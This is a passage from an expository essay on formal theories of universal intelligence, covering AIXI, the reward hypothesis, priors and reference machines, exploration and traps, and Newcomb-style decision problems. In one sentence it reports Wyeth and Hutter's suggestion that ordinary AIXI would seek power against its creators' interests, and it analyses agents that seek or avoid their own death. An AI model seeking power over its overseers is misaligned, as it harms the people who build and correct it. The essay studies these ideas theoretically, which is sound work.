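Even if the judge chooses the goal, the formula covers only goals that can be expressed as rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what this requires. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories.

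If the reward may depend on the whole history, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are enough. They guarantee a utility function, and the reward for each step can be the change that step makes to the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, but calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened.

Most work on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, uses *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the latest observation and action. For these, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Write $t \cdot h$ for a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$. The preferences fit a Markov reward exactly when there is a utility function of the form

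$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for step $t$ and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by $\gamma(t)$. It can weaken a preference or cancel it, but not reverse it.

Many ordinary preferences break this rule. Suppose someone wants fish for dinner after a lunch of meat, and meat after a lunch of fish. The first preference requires fish to have higher utility than meat at dinner, and the second requires the opposite. A Markov reward for each meal can't express both, but a reward that depends on lunch and dinner together can.

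*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example in which an agent on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies do this, but a reward that depends only on position and action can't make these four better than all others. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal moves from every square, so an agent can switch between them without losing reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) makes the general point that any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is also optimal.

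Abel and colleagues devised an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. They applied it to random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable Markov reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became more varied. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them.

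Universal intelligence avoids most of these limits because Legg and Hutter let an environment's rewards depend on the whole history. The environment that rewards changing actions is one example. But history-dependent rewards can't capture every task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. The same is true of history-dependent rewards, because a random policy's expected reward is an average over policies that don't use chance, and at least one of those must do as well.

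Some goals also break von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals with constraints. For example, a taxi firm might want as much profit as possible while keeping its average delay to 10 minutes or less. One plan earns \$60 per trip with a delay of 10 minutes, and another earns \$100 with a delay of 15 minutes. The firm prefers the first because the second exceeds the limit. If the firm mixes each plan half and half with staying in the garage, which has no profit or delay, the averages become \$30 and 5 minutes for the first, and \$50 and 7.5 minutes for the second. The firm now prefers the second mixture, because both are within the limit and the second earns more. This reversal violates Independence, so no reward function expresses the firm's goal.

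*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single number can't represent goals that the agent is unable to compare, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals. Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor reject the reward hypothesis, which seems about as strong as the axioms it relies on. If a sensible agent can have gaps in its preferences, the formula probably leaves out some sensible goals. Even if the hypothesis is true and the formula covers every goal a judge might set, the stamp collector still scores 0 because its own goal doesn't count.

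### Utilities over whole histories

Cole Wyeth and Hutter remove this restriction in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their version of AIXI maximises a utility function over histories, so the environment no longer has to supply a reward. The agent could value stamps, for example, and it would have the same goal in every environment instead of discovering a new one each time. Part of their motive is safety. They suggest that ordinary AIXI would probably seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it, even at their expense.

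Replacing rewards with a general utility function exposes a problem with AIXI's prior. The prior includes programs that at some point stop making predictions, because no algorithm can identify and remove them all. Suppose a program predicts that the next observation will be "cold" with probability 0.5 and "warm" with probability 0.3, and gives no other possibilities, so 0.2 of the probability is missing. Ordinary AIXI adds up the rewards received before the program stops, which amounts to assuming that no more rewards will follow. With a general utility function, we have to decide what the missing probability means.

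It can be interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. They prove that, for an agent maximising reward, this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on the range of rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, death becomes the best outcome, so the agent seeks it. In standard reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant makes no difference, because the agent can't leave. Alexander and Hutter compare leaving to quitting a slot machine. Nobody should quit a machine that always pays between \$0 and \$1, but anyone should quit one that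 always charges between \$0 and \$1.

An agent can't learn from its own death, which gives AIXI a biased view of danger. Each time it survives, it becomes more confident that it was never at risk. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of death on the path it is taking tends to zero, even when the true chance does not. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

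The other interpretation is ignorance. On this view the history continues, but the program gives no information about how. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability among possible continuations, and Wyeth and Hutter examine the rule of judging each policy by its worst case. (The mathematical tool for this is called the Choquet integral.)

The two interpretations can recommend opposite actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 pays a reward of 1 and action 2 pays a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2 there is a 1/2 chance that the environment stops before paying. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking action 2 is worth

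$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

since the chance of still being alive to receive the reward at step $t$ is also $2^{-t}$. If stopping means ignorance, the worst that can happen afterwards is a reward of 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest reward there is. Always taking action 2 therefore guarantees at least 1 in total, plus an extra 1 at each step for which the environment is still making predictions:

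$$1 + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

An agent that fears death should choose action 1, while one that is merely ignorant should choose action 2. The two interpretations agree if rewards can't be negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives a reward of 0, as death does. Both then give ordinary AIXI's value.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of death. They also admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify expecting the worst. Another option is to scale up the remaining probabilities, so that "cold" gets 0.625 and "warm" gets 0.375, but there seems to be no standard way to do this. A designer who accepts the death interpretation must decide how much a life that ends at each point is worth, while one who prefers the ignorance interpretation must choose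 a rule for acting without probabilities.

A judge could give the stamp collector the credit it deserves by using a general utility function in place of reward. But each utility function would then have its own score, and the zero and unit of each function are arbitrary, so two agents that scored 0.6, one for collecting stamps and the other for earning reward, would not necessarily be equally intelligent.

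## How far does the prior decide what counts as best?

Legg and Hutter's score ranks agents only once someone has chosen a reference machine, because the machine determines the weight of every environment. The no-free-lunch theorems show that if we avoided this choice by giving all environments equal weight, every agent would get the same score.

### No free lunch

Suppose a company is looking for oil at three sites in a line, and each site either has oil or is dry. There are eight possible maps. If all eight are equally likely, then whatever the company finds at the first site, the second and third sites each have oil in half of the remaining maps. So even after finding oil at the first site, the company is no more likely to find it at the neighboring site than at the farthest one.

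Now suppose that oil lies in continuous fields, which rules out the two maps in which wet and dry sites alternate. After a strike at the first site, three maps remain. Two have oil at the second site and one has oil at the third, so drilling next door is the better strategy.

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the general result in 1997. If every assignment of values to points is equally likely, all search methods that never check the same point twice do equally well on average. A method that climbs towards higher values finds the highest point no sooner, on average, than one that walks downhill. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that the result holds for a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set contains every rearrangement of each problem in it. Once we rule out the alternating maps, the set contains wet-wet-dry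 but not wet-dry-wet, so the theorem no longer applies. Igel and Toussaint point out that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a version for agents. The environments are machines with a fixed number of internal states that never return to a state they have left, and all of these machines are equally likely. Every agent then gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. Suppose the possible rewards are 0 and 1. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is another that is identical except that it gives 0 there. The agent cannot have visited that state before, so it behaves the same way in both environments until it arrives, and the two rewards average 0.5. A highly capable agent and one that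 acts at random therefore both score 0.5.

Hibbard argues that our universe satisfies the condition on states because entropy keeps increasing. People can still learn, because new situations resemble old ones. A useful measure of intelligence therefore has to favour environments where the past helps predict the future.

Few people think that the uniform prior describes our world. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the no free lunch theorems misguided, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure, which suits the biases of neural networks. This is a good reason not to worry about the theorems in practice, but it relies on a fact about our world, so it doesn't give us a way to rank agents without assumptions about their environments.

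The simplicity prior makes a weaker assumption, that the environment has structure of some kind. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, defend it as roughly what we get by feeding random bits to a computer. They prove that it offers a free lunch, meaning that some search methods beat others on average. The proof compares two problems in which one point has the value 1 and the rest have 0. If the 1 is at the first point, a short program describes the problem however many points there are. If it is at an arbitrary point, the program has to specify the position. The two problems are rearrangements of each other, but the prior gives them different weights, so the no-free-lunch condition fails.

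The free lunch is small, though. Finding one wet site among a million takes about 500,000 attempts on average if every position is equally likely, and no method can improve on this. Describing such a map takes only about 20 bits for the position, plus a constant, whereas a random map takes about a million bits. The simplicity prior therefore gives these hard problems a fixed share of the weight, and the expected number of attempts still grows in proportion to the number of sites. (The guaranteed growth may be extremely slow. For a search program 100 bits long, one bound is around $2^{-100}$ attempts per site.) Everitt and colleagues conclude that we cannot judge how hard a problem is from its simplicity alone.

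### The reference machine matters less for prediction

If we accept the simplicity prior, we still have to choose the machine on which to measure simplicity. For prediction, the *invariance theorem* limits the damage from a bad choice. Suppose machine $V$ can run any program written for machine $U$ if we put a translating program of $c$ bits in front. Write $P_U(x)$ for the probability that $U$ prints the string $x$ when we feed it random bits. Every program that prints $x$ on $U$ gives us a program for $V$ that is $c$ bits longer, so

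$$P_U(x) \le 2^{c}\, P_V(x).$$

The same holds in the other direction, with a different constant. Hutter proved that someone who uses this prior to predict a computable sequence of 0s and 1s makes at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's description length in mistakes. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to that length, and hence to the limit on mistakes, so the extra mistakes hardly matter in a long enough sequence.

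Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example of a bad machine. If we toss a coin a million times and record the results as a string, an ordinary machine prints that string with probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. But we can build another machine that prints the string when its program is the single bit 0, and otherwise reads a 1 and then behaves like the ordinary machine. This new machine is still universal, but it prints the string with probability greater than 1/2.

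A predictor that uses the bad machine starts out expecting those million coin tosses. If the actual sequence is different, the first wrong bit rules out the one-bit program, and from then on the predictor behaves almost as if it had used the ordinary machine. The choice of reference machine therefore usually matters little for prediction, provided there is plenty of data. Potapov and Rodionov warn in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* that overcoming a poor choice can take extremely large amounts of data.

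### Why the guarantee fails for action

A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior makes it avoid an action, it may never get the evidence that would lead it to take that action.

Scores add up rewards across environments using the prior weights, and no amount of data changes those weights. We can see the effect by reversing the description lengths in the earlier toy example, so that environment A takes 3 bits and environment C takes 1.

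| Environment | Description length | Weight | P's expected reward | Q's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted score** | | | **0.2625** | **0.7125** |

P previously scored 0.525 to Q's 0.4875. Now Q scores much higher, although both agents behave exactly as before and no description length has changed by more than 2 bits. A 2-bit difference would hardly matter when predicting a long sequence.

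Hibbard showed that a suitable machine can make the score depend almost entirely on a single environment. The machine produces the chosen environment when its program is "1", and the programs for all other environments must start with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and we can make the total weight of the others as small as we like by lengthening the string. If the chosen environment is a game of chess, Deep Blue will get nearly the highest possible score.

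### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

Leike and Hutter ask how a bad reference machine affects AIXI. They allow any prior that gives every computable environment some weight, so AIXI never rules out the true environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does a policy's value, which is its expected discounted reward.

Under their *indifference prior*, AIXI assigns every policy the same value, provided that only rewards from the first $m$ steps count. The reference machine uses the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask. Where the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions before passing them to the environment. If only one step counts, for example, every environment has an equally likely counterpart with left and right swapped, so going left has the same expected reward as going right. With more steps, the random mask scrambles the whole sequence of actions, so the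 agent's actions don't affect what it expects to observe. This machine is rather strange, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the result fails if we increase the number of steps that count without also changing the machine.

The *dogmatic prior* is more worrying because it works for an agent that cares about the infinite future. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as always twitching, and any ordinary prior mixture of environments, $\xi$. Like the disaster environment that justified twitching earlier, the environment $\nu$ matches $\xi$ until the agent departs from $\pi$. The agent then goes to "hell", where every reward is 0 forever. The new prior mixture is

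$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. The agent gives $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ a probability of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are about 99% and 1%. Departing from $\pi$ is worth nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most

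$$\frac{0.01}{1.01} \approx 0.0099.$$

Following $\pi$ has the same expected value under $\xi'$ as under $\xi$. If that value is above 0.01, following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice. The twitching robot will stop twitching only if it expects almost no reward from it, since it then has little to lose.

The dogmatic machine can run any program for the ordinary machine with a prefix of about 7 bits, so this bias is small when measured in program length. A prefix that short adds at most a modest number of mistakes for a predictor, but it can keep an agent from ever exploring.

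The same construction makes AIXI fail at tasks that look easy. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for $\pi$ will earn an average of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing earns 1/2. Given a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something.

These results undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. Leike and Hutter start with a policy that scores very close to the minimum under one prior, then give AIXI a second prior that makes it dogmatic about following that policy. This AIXI is optimal under its own prior but scores close to the minimum under the first. We can also keep AIXI's prior fixed and change the prior used to score it. If AIXI's first action is to go left, the scoring prior can put 99% of its weight on an environment where going left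 first leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. We can even choose a scoring prior under which a policy of doing nothing comes as close as we like to the maximum score.

### Can we avoid weighting environments?

Pareto optimality does not require weighting environments by a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too, if we count all computable environments.

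A clever policy does not dominate the twitching robot, because the robot does better in at least one computable environment. The two policies must take different actions after some history. An environment can reproduce this history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent twitches next and 0 forever if it does anything else. This environment is computable because its program needs to contain only a finite history and one action.

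When there were only two possible states of the bridge, doing the opposite of the radio bulletin was dominated. It is no longer dominated if we add a world in which the police delay every driver for hours except those who do the opposite of the bulletin. Wald's theorem gave us a reason to act as though we had some prior, but once we include every computable world, acting this way no longer restricts what we do.

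### Where the prior stops mattering

In some settings, experience corrects a bad prior. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as long as it keeps following that policy. The twitching robot will therefore eventually learn how much reward it gets from twitching, but it may never learn the value of the actions it avoids.

The prior also does less harm if the agent cares only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter note that no threat of later punishment, however severe, can deter such an agent from pursuing that reward. AIXI therefore succeeds at predicting sequences in this case.

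Another exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The process is ergodic if, roughly, the agent can always get back to any state, so it can recover from any mistake. If the prior covers only such environments, and the agent looks further and further ahead as it gets older, its performance approaches the best possible. In such an environment, the robot can try the charger and go back to twitching if the result is worse. But the dogmatic prior involves a mistake that the robot can't undo, and many computable environments allow such mistakes.

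### Optimal in the long run

If the prior mainly affects an agent's early choices, we might ask only that it act optimally in the end. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this standard. Let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the highest expected value available in environment $\mu$ after the history up to step $t$, and let $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ be the value of continuing with policy $\pi$. The policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if

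$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0$$

in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of these gaps over all steps so far tends to 0. The weak version allows the agent to make serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI doesn't meet the weak standard, because it eventually stops exploring. Hutter had conjectured that it would. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as automatically resolving the trade-off between exploring and using what it knows, since it explores only when it expects this to be useful, but its prior determines that expectation.

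Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with an agent that chooses between two actions. The safe action always pays 0.5. The risky one pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it pays 0 forever. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to "forever", 1/4 to the risky action paying from the start, and smaller probabilities to later starting times. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and we scale values so that earning 0.5 forever is worth 0.5. Trying the risky action once at the start and then acting on the result is worth

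$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the risky action will never pay is now 102/103, and one more attempt is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

The agent will never try the risky action again. If that action starts yielding reward at step 101, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on. It calculated correctly, and giving up was optimal under its prior.

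No deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least with computable discounting. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with an environment in which going up gives a reward of 0.5 and going down gives none. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of downward moves. We can then build a second environment in which going down for long enough unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The policy never goes down for that long, so it gets the same results as in the first environment and misses the higher reward.

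Computable deterministic policies also fail the weak standard. An environment can compute the policy's next action and give a reward of 1 for any other action.

The first of these proofs need not apply to an agent that acts partly at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes one called Inq, short for "inquisitive". Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. Its probability of exploring tends to 0, but it never stops exploring for good. For example, an agent can do this by exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit. Inq meets the strong standard in every computable environment if there is a limit on how far ahead it looks. Leike and Hutter's 2015 survey of notions of optimality had listed this as impossible.

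Inq's guarantee holds for any prior that gives every environment some weight and has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. BayesExp, an earlier agent, meets the weak standard with any reference machine. It explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. Another method, Thompson sampling, picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends this kind of exploration as a remedy for bad priors. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) gives a similar guarantee for optimistic agents, but only for more limited classes of environments.

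Exploration of this kind would free the robot from the dogmatic prior. Obeying the dogma gives the robot no evidence about whether the threat of hell is real, so it can always learn something by disobeying. Inq would eventually disobey, and if the threat was false, a single positive reward would refute it.

### Exploring can lead into traps

If the threat was real, the robot is now in hell forever. By the definition of asymptotic optimality, it is still acting optimally, because the definition considers only the best it could do from its present position, however it got there, and no policy could earn more from hell. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and think it unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with irreversible mistakes.

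Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no way of getting nearly the maximum reward forever. They prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets any recognisable chance to destroy itself.

The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it tries some sequence of actions only finitely often, despite having endless opportunities. Then some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but in it one more attempt leads to heaven. An agent that must eventually do well in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility. If one of the things it tries has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $0.99^n$, which tends to 0. A slightly weaker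 version of the result covers agents that meet only the weak standard, including BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent.

One of the authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

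Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes hands control to the mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to 0. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. This seems a sensible way to build a safer agent, but its performance is guaranteed only relative to the mentor's, and it relies on the mentor's judgment about what is safe to try.

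It is hard to define intelligence by asymptotic optimality without relying on a prior. An agent can overcome any prior if it tests everything, including what everyone would call suicidal. But an agent that refuses some of these tests needs a reason to think them dangerous before trying them, and that reason has to come from its own prior or somebody else's.

### Is there a natural reference machine?

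Dogmatic priors look contrived, and one way to rule them out would be to require a "natural" reference machine. Müller tried to define "natural" precisely. A machine that prints a million coin tosses when given a single 0 seems unnatural, and it is also hard to imitate. The ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate it, although it can imitate the ordinary machine after reading a single 1.

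Müller therefore imagined machines turning into one another at random. A universal machine that has read one bit of its program behaves like another machine, which reads another bit, and so on. If this process spent a stable long-run share of its time at each machine, the shares would measure how natural each machine is. We could then use the shares as weights to average over all machines instead of choosing one.

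Müller showed that no such shares exist by constructing an endless sequence of universal machines, each very likely to turn into the next. Once the process enters the sequence, it may never come back. Müller compares this to a computer virus, since each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

A deeper obstacle is that any machine's outputs can be relabelled, for example by swapping 0s and 1s. The relabelled machines imitate each other exactly as the originals did, so a method based only on imitation has to give a string and its relabelled version the same probability. Because there are infinitely many ways to relabel, infinitely many strings would have equal probability, which is impossible unless each one gets zero. Restricting the process to a smaller set of machines sometimes works, but relabelling the whole set produces another that is just as good. Müller concludes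 that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

This seems right if the goal is to single out one machine by mathematics alone, but we may still be able to exclude the worst ones. Hutter has discussed a proposal to accept a machine only if a short program can simulate it on some standard machine. We could also require that a short program can simulate the standard machine on it. The bad machine in Müller's example fails the first test because the program that simulates it has to contain the million coin tosses.

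Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The tests also seem too weak, judging by their figures. A program that runs the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes about 7 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The length of the program for the other direction is a constant plus the description lengths of the standard machine, the number $\varepsilon$ and the policy the agent is dogmatic about. The policy "always twitch" has a very short description, so a limit on program length would exclude complicated dogmas more readily than simple ones, and a simple dogma is enough to make AIXI useless.

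### A prior as knowledge

Another response is to stop looking for a neutral prior. Potapov and Rodionov want an agent that can learn anything in principle but is "biased towards our world". They consider the freedom to choose the reference machine useful because it lets designers build in what they already know, so the agent needs less data.

Hibbard makes a similar suggestion for measuring intelligence. He would describe environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world and let an agent recognise when two situations are close. He would also set a minimum program length, so that a few environments with very short programs could not dominate the score, and a maximum length to keep the number of environments finite.

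These proposals would probably give sensible rankings, but they change what the score means. An agent with a high score is good at dealing with worlds like ours, as the people who wrote the test understand them. That is a reasonable thing to measure, though it means giving up on a universal standard that assumes almost nothing about the world.

Cole Wyeth, who has studied AIXI with general utility functions, accepts that the choice of machine expresses knowledge but does not think that bad priors defeat the theory. An agent ought to avoid an experiment that it expects to do more harm than good, so Wyeth regards AIXI's caution as desirable. AIXI also learns to predict the results of its actions. If it wrongly expects an action to be harmful, we can correct that expectation by giving it a suitable history to learn from, instead of leaving it to try the action itself.

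This works surprisingly well against the dogmatic prior. Suppose a teacher takes over the robot's controls for one step and rolls it towards the charger, and the robot receives a positive reward. That reward was impossible under the environment $\nu$, so the probability of $\nu$ falls from 99% to 0, leaving only the ordinary mixture $\xi$. However, the teacher has to know in advance that rolling to the charger is safe, and the robot can't use its prior to tell this teacher from one who is about to send it to hell.

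Wyeth's defence gives us good reason to call AIXI rational relative to its prior, but it doesn't help us compare two AIXIs with different reference machines. Each gets the highest possible score on its own machine and may do badly on the other's. To say which is more intelligent, we have to choose a third machine or decide which of the two priors is closer to the truth about the world.

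## What is the best action for an agent that is part of its world?

Two judges who agree on a prior and a utility function can still disagree about which action is best. To identify the best action, they must compare what would happen if the agent took each available action. The agent will take only one, so the judges need a rule for working out the results of actions that never occur, and neither the prior nor the utility function provides one.

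When we compare the driver's two routes, the bridge and the road, we hold the state of the bridge fixed, because it is open or closed whatever the driver does. The formula for an optimal policy also holds the environment fixed while varying the action, because each environment $\mu$ is a process that takes any action and returns an observation. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask what happens when the agent is part of the environment. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will select exactly one action. They thought that working out what the world would be like if the same program selected a different action required a theory of counterfactuals that nobody had.

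### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent sees a transparent box holding \$1,000 and an opaque box holding either \$1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed one-boxing.

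*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a version in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. Suppose the agent wants money and, before deciding, thinks it is equally likely to take either action. It then has the following beliefs.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 37.5% | 12.5% |
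| Agent takes both boxes | 12.5% | 37.5% |

*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by the probabilities of the possible states $s$ given that the agent takes it. *Causal decision theory*, in the version by the philosopher David Lewis, counts only what the action brings about, so it uses the plain probabilities of states that the agent can't influence:

$$\text{evidential: } \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s) \qquad\qquad \text{causal: } \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

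Given that the agent takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.75, so one-boxing has an evidential value of \$750,000. Two-boxing has an evidential value of $0.25 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$, or \$251,000. On the causal calculation, the opaque box is full with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, so one-boxing is worth \$500,000 and two-boxing \$501,000.

The two calculations use the same beliefs and utilities but give different best actions, even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, while causal decision theory recommends two-boxing at any accuracy, because the second box always adds \$1,000 to whatever is already in the first.

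We can't avoid choosing between causal and evidential decision theory by holding everything outside the agent fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also wasted if he is going to fail. He ignores the effect of studying on his chance of passing, which both theories take into account. The theories disagree only when an action is a sign of something it doesn't cause. This can happen without a predictor, for example when a medical condition makes people more likely to behave in a certain way.

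One-boxers mainly argue from results, since people who take one box tend to leave with far more money. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Someone who takes one box and finds a million would have had \$1,001,000 by taking both, and this is true even if the predictor never errs. They can also grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, while insisting that the act itself is a mistake. (The preparation has to come early enough. As Cooper and colleagues point out, if the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth, a causal theorist who plans at any later age will still plan to two-box.)

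The standard complaint against evidential decision theory is that it tells agents to "manage the news". Soares and Fallenstein make this vivid with an AI that trades shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it \$150 million. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly learns whether the scandal will happen. The researcher then demands \$100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The AI knows all this. When the demand arrives, paying would be excellent evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends paying, although the payment does nothing to prevent one. In millions of dollars, an AI that pays such demands loses on average

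$$0.996 \times 100 + 0.004 \times 150 = 100.2,$$

and one that refuses them loses $0.004 \times 150 = 0.6$.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, found a conflict related to Newcomb's problem that arises from bad memory alone and needs no predictor. A driver has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and passing both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and on reaching one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed another.

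Any plan must therefore treat both exits the same way. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each, the plan is worth

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0.

Now the driver reaches an exit. Someone following the best plan reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so the probability of being at the first is $1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6$. Continuing with probability $p$ from here on seems to be worth

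$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p).$$

This is 1.6 at $p = 2/3$ but reaches its maximum of 1.8 at $p = 1/3$. The driver apparently ought to exit more often than planned, even though everything he has learned since leaving the bar was already certain there. Yet a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both exits would average only $V(1/3) = 1$.

The calculation uses 0.6, which depends on the old plan, and doesn't account for the fact that a driver who continues less often also reaches the second exit less often. If the driver's beliefs must match the rule the driver adopts, the only rule this reasoning gives no reason to change is continuing with probability 4/9. That rule is worth about 1.19, still less than 4/3.

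Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. On their view, a driver at one exit chooses only what to do there and should take the behaviour at the other exit as given. If that behaviour is to continue with probability 2/3, exiting now is worth $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. Continuing now is worth

$$0.6\left(\tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times 1\right) + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6.$$

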